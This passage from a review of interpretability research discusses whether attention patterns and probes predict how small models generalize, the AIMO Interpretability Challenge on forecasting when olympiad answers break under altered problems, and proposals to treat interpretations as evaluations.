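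They also predicted which rule new models would follow, without using the models' behavior on unfamiliar strings. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

| Predictor | New models, known settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks broken nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
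| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were known, they predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did. With new settings, that predictor was close to guessing, while the internal ones still worked moderately well. This is consistent with internal evidence helping where records of past results run out. But the general statistics, which include how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string, did at least as well as the head that Li and colleagues had interpreted, so using the internal evidence didn't require understanding it.

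#### The ablation result

To test whether the heads cause the behavior they predict, Li and colleagues then forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly. Some heads always attend to the positions where the nesting is broken, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, attend to those positions only if the nesting is still broken at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more after the ablation, even though both kinds of head were equally good predictors that a model followed it.

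However, the heads in this test aren't quite the same as those used for the forecasts. Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings for the forecasts, but by their behavior on unfamiliar strings for this ablation result. A quarter of the sign-matching heads behave differently on the two kinds of string. When Li and colleagues used familiar strings to classify the heads for the ablation as well, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule whichever kind of head a model had. So the heads used for the forecasts may support the rule after all.

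A second experiment gives clearer evidence that an internal sign can predict a model's behavior without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Li and colleagues studied 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main verb's "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move whichever auxiliary comes first will move "doesn't". Models with a head that attends to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to move the right word on unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of 0.76). Ablating those heads changed the models' behavior by less than one percentage point on average, though other heads may have taken over. The sign is only moderately useful, since 76% of the models with such a head mostly followed the right rule, compared with roughly 67% of all 79.

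The parentheses experiment suggests caution about mechanisms tested only on familiar data. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24.

These forecasts are about whole models rather than single questions, and they require many similar models to compare. Nobody can train hundreds of versions of a leading commercial model to find out which attention patterns go with which behavior.

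### Will a correct olympiad answer survive a change?

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition to predict failures when nobody knows in advance what mechanism a model uses to answer a question. (AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems.) Entrants receive an olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still answer correctly after certain changes to the problem.

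The plan was to use 180 problems, with 150 for training and 30 kept secret for the final test. Half of each set would be problems that had not appeared on the internet. Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that computes the answer step by step. If a problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for a length, the organizers can change the sides and use the program to compute the new answer. With at least eight models, this would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

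The organizers can reword a problem, rename its variables, move the mathematics to a different setting, or add irrelevant information or typos. Experts can also make changes that exploit mathematical conventions, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution. A case counts as "spurious" if the model solves the original but fails most of the altered versions, and otherwise as "robust". The organizers leave out unclear cases and score each entrant by the percentage of the remaining cases it classifies correctly.

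As examples of large drops in accuracy, Štefánik and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after it was reworded, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after the organizers added typing errors. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, Gemini went from six right answers to three, and a drop at least that large would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

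They tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using cross-validation on a sample of the data:

| Method | Accuracy | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | n/a |
| Probe on the last token of the problem | 58.4% | ±7.5 |
| Confidence signals during the written reasoning | 69.2% | ±10.1 |

The probe was barely better than guessing. Both figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result from several types of classifier. The confidence signals also use more information, because they come from the model's reasoning, while the probe is applied before that reasoning starts. Neither method identifies a mechanism.

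A high score in the competition wouldn't necessarily be a success for interpretability either, because the rules allow entrants to use any statistics from a model's outputs. Each submission has up to an hour per problem on eight GPUs, so an entrant could presumably run the model on a few altered versions of each problem and see whether its answers change.

According to the challenge's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the robust model for each problem is the highest-ranked one that passes every check, and the spurious model is the highest-ranked one that fails at least one. If some models pass far more often than others, an entrant could also do well by knowing which model produced an answer. The organizers plan to report results for each model separately, which would expose this shortcut.

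*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), one of the entries, raises a more basic problem with the labels. It reports that the labelled data contained only 71 cases from 36 problems, far fewer than the organizers had planned. With 71 cases, even a fixed rule's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points. Most of the labels also depended on one kind of change, adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. A model that fails this test might have solved the original problem soundly but not questioned the added premise. That would be a different weakness from the reliance on shortcuts that the word "spurious" suggests.

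The entry also found that predictors trained on altered MATH problems didn't work on the competition's data. Most of the MATH labels depended on a different change, moving the problem to a new setting. This would be expected if the two changes expose different weaknesses and a single "robust" label hides the difference. The entry itself relies on problem difficulty, which it measures by the length of another model's reasoning. It trains linear probes to predict this difficulty from the tested model's activations on the prompt.

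The organizers scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026, before a workshop later that month, but no results seem to have been published yet.

### Should interpretations count as evaluations?

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation could evaluate a model as a benchmark does if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They link each requirement to a use. To repair a known failure, a developer needs a falsifiable claim about its cause. To find faulty reasoning behind answers that look fine, a developer needs an interpretation that stays the same across repeated analyses and different inputs. To find failures that nobody has noticed, a developer needs an interpretation that predicts what the model will do in new conditions.

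Interpretations sometimes meet the first of these needs. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which strengthening SAE features for regular expressions (a notation for searching text) improved a model's code on examples that required them. But they also describe interpretations that failed when the data changed. Kissane and colleagues found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat conversations that did not generalize to ordinary web text. A developer using that feature to monitor refusals could have relied on it only for inputs that resembled chats.

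Another of their examples shows that a benchmark can also mislead people about a mechanism. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Researchers discovered that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, because the datasets contained telltale wording. Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use this shortcut, so its presence in the data doesn't show that a particular model relies on it.

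Lee and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to design tests from a model's internals. Suppose nobody had noticed that translation models confuse gender with profession. A researcher who found the two entangled in the activations could write sentences that break the usual pairing, such as ones about female doctors, and predict that the model would get them wrong. For this to be a real prediction, the researcher would have to choose a measure of entanglement in advance, because different measures can lead to different predictions. Lee and colleagues don't choose a measure or run the experiment.

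This approach has worked in at least one case. Li and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues of how a model performs a counting task. After inspecting the model's attention patterns, the researchers proposed a specific way to make it fail, then confirmed their explanation by constructing an input that acted as a kind of visual illusion. Understanding the mechanism helped them decide what to test, which a probe trained on past failures couldn't have done.

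Lee and colleagues may be too strict about which methods can make predictions. They rate attention patterns as failing all three requirements, and SAEs and probes as possibly predictive. But Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict, with some success, how their small models would treat unfamiliar strings and sentences. The predictions were imperfect, and the attention heads behind them would have been poor targets for a repair.
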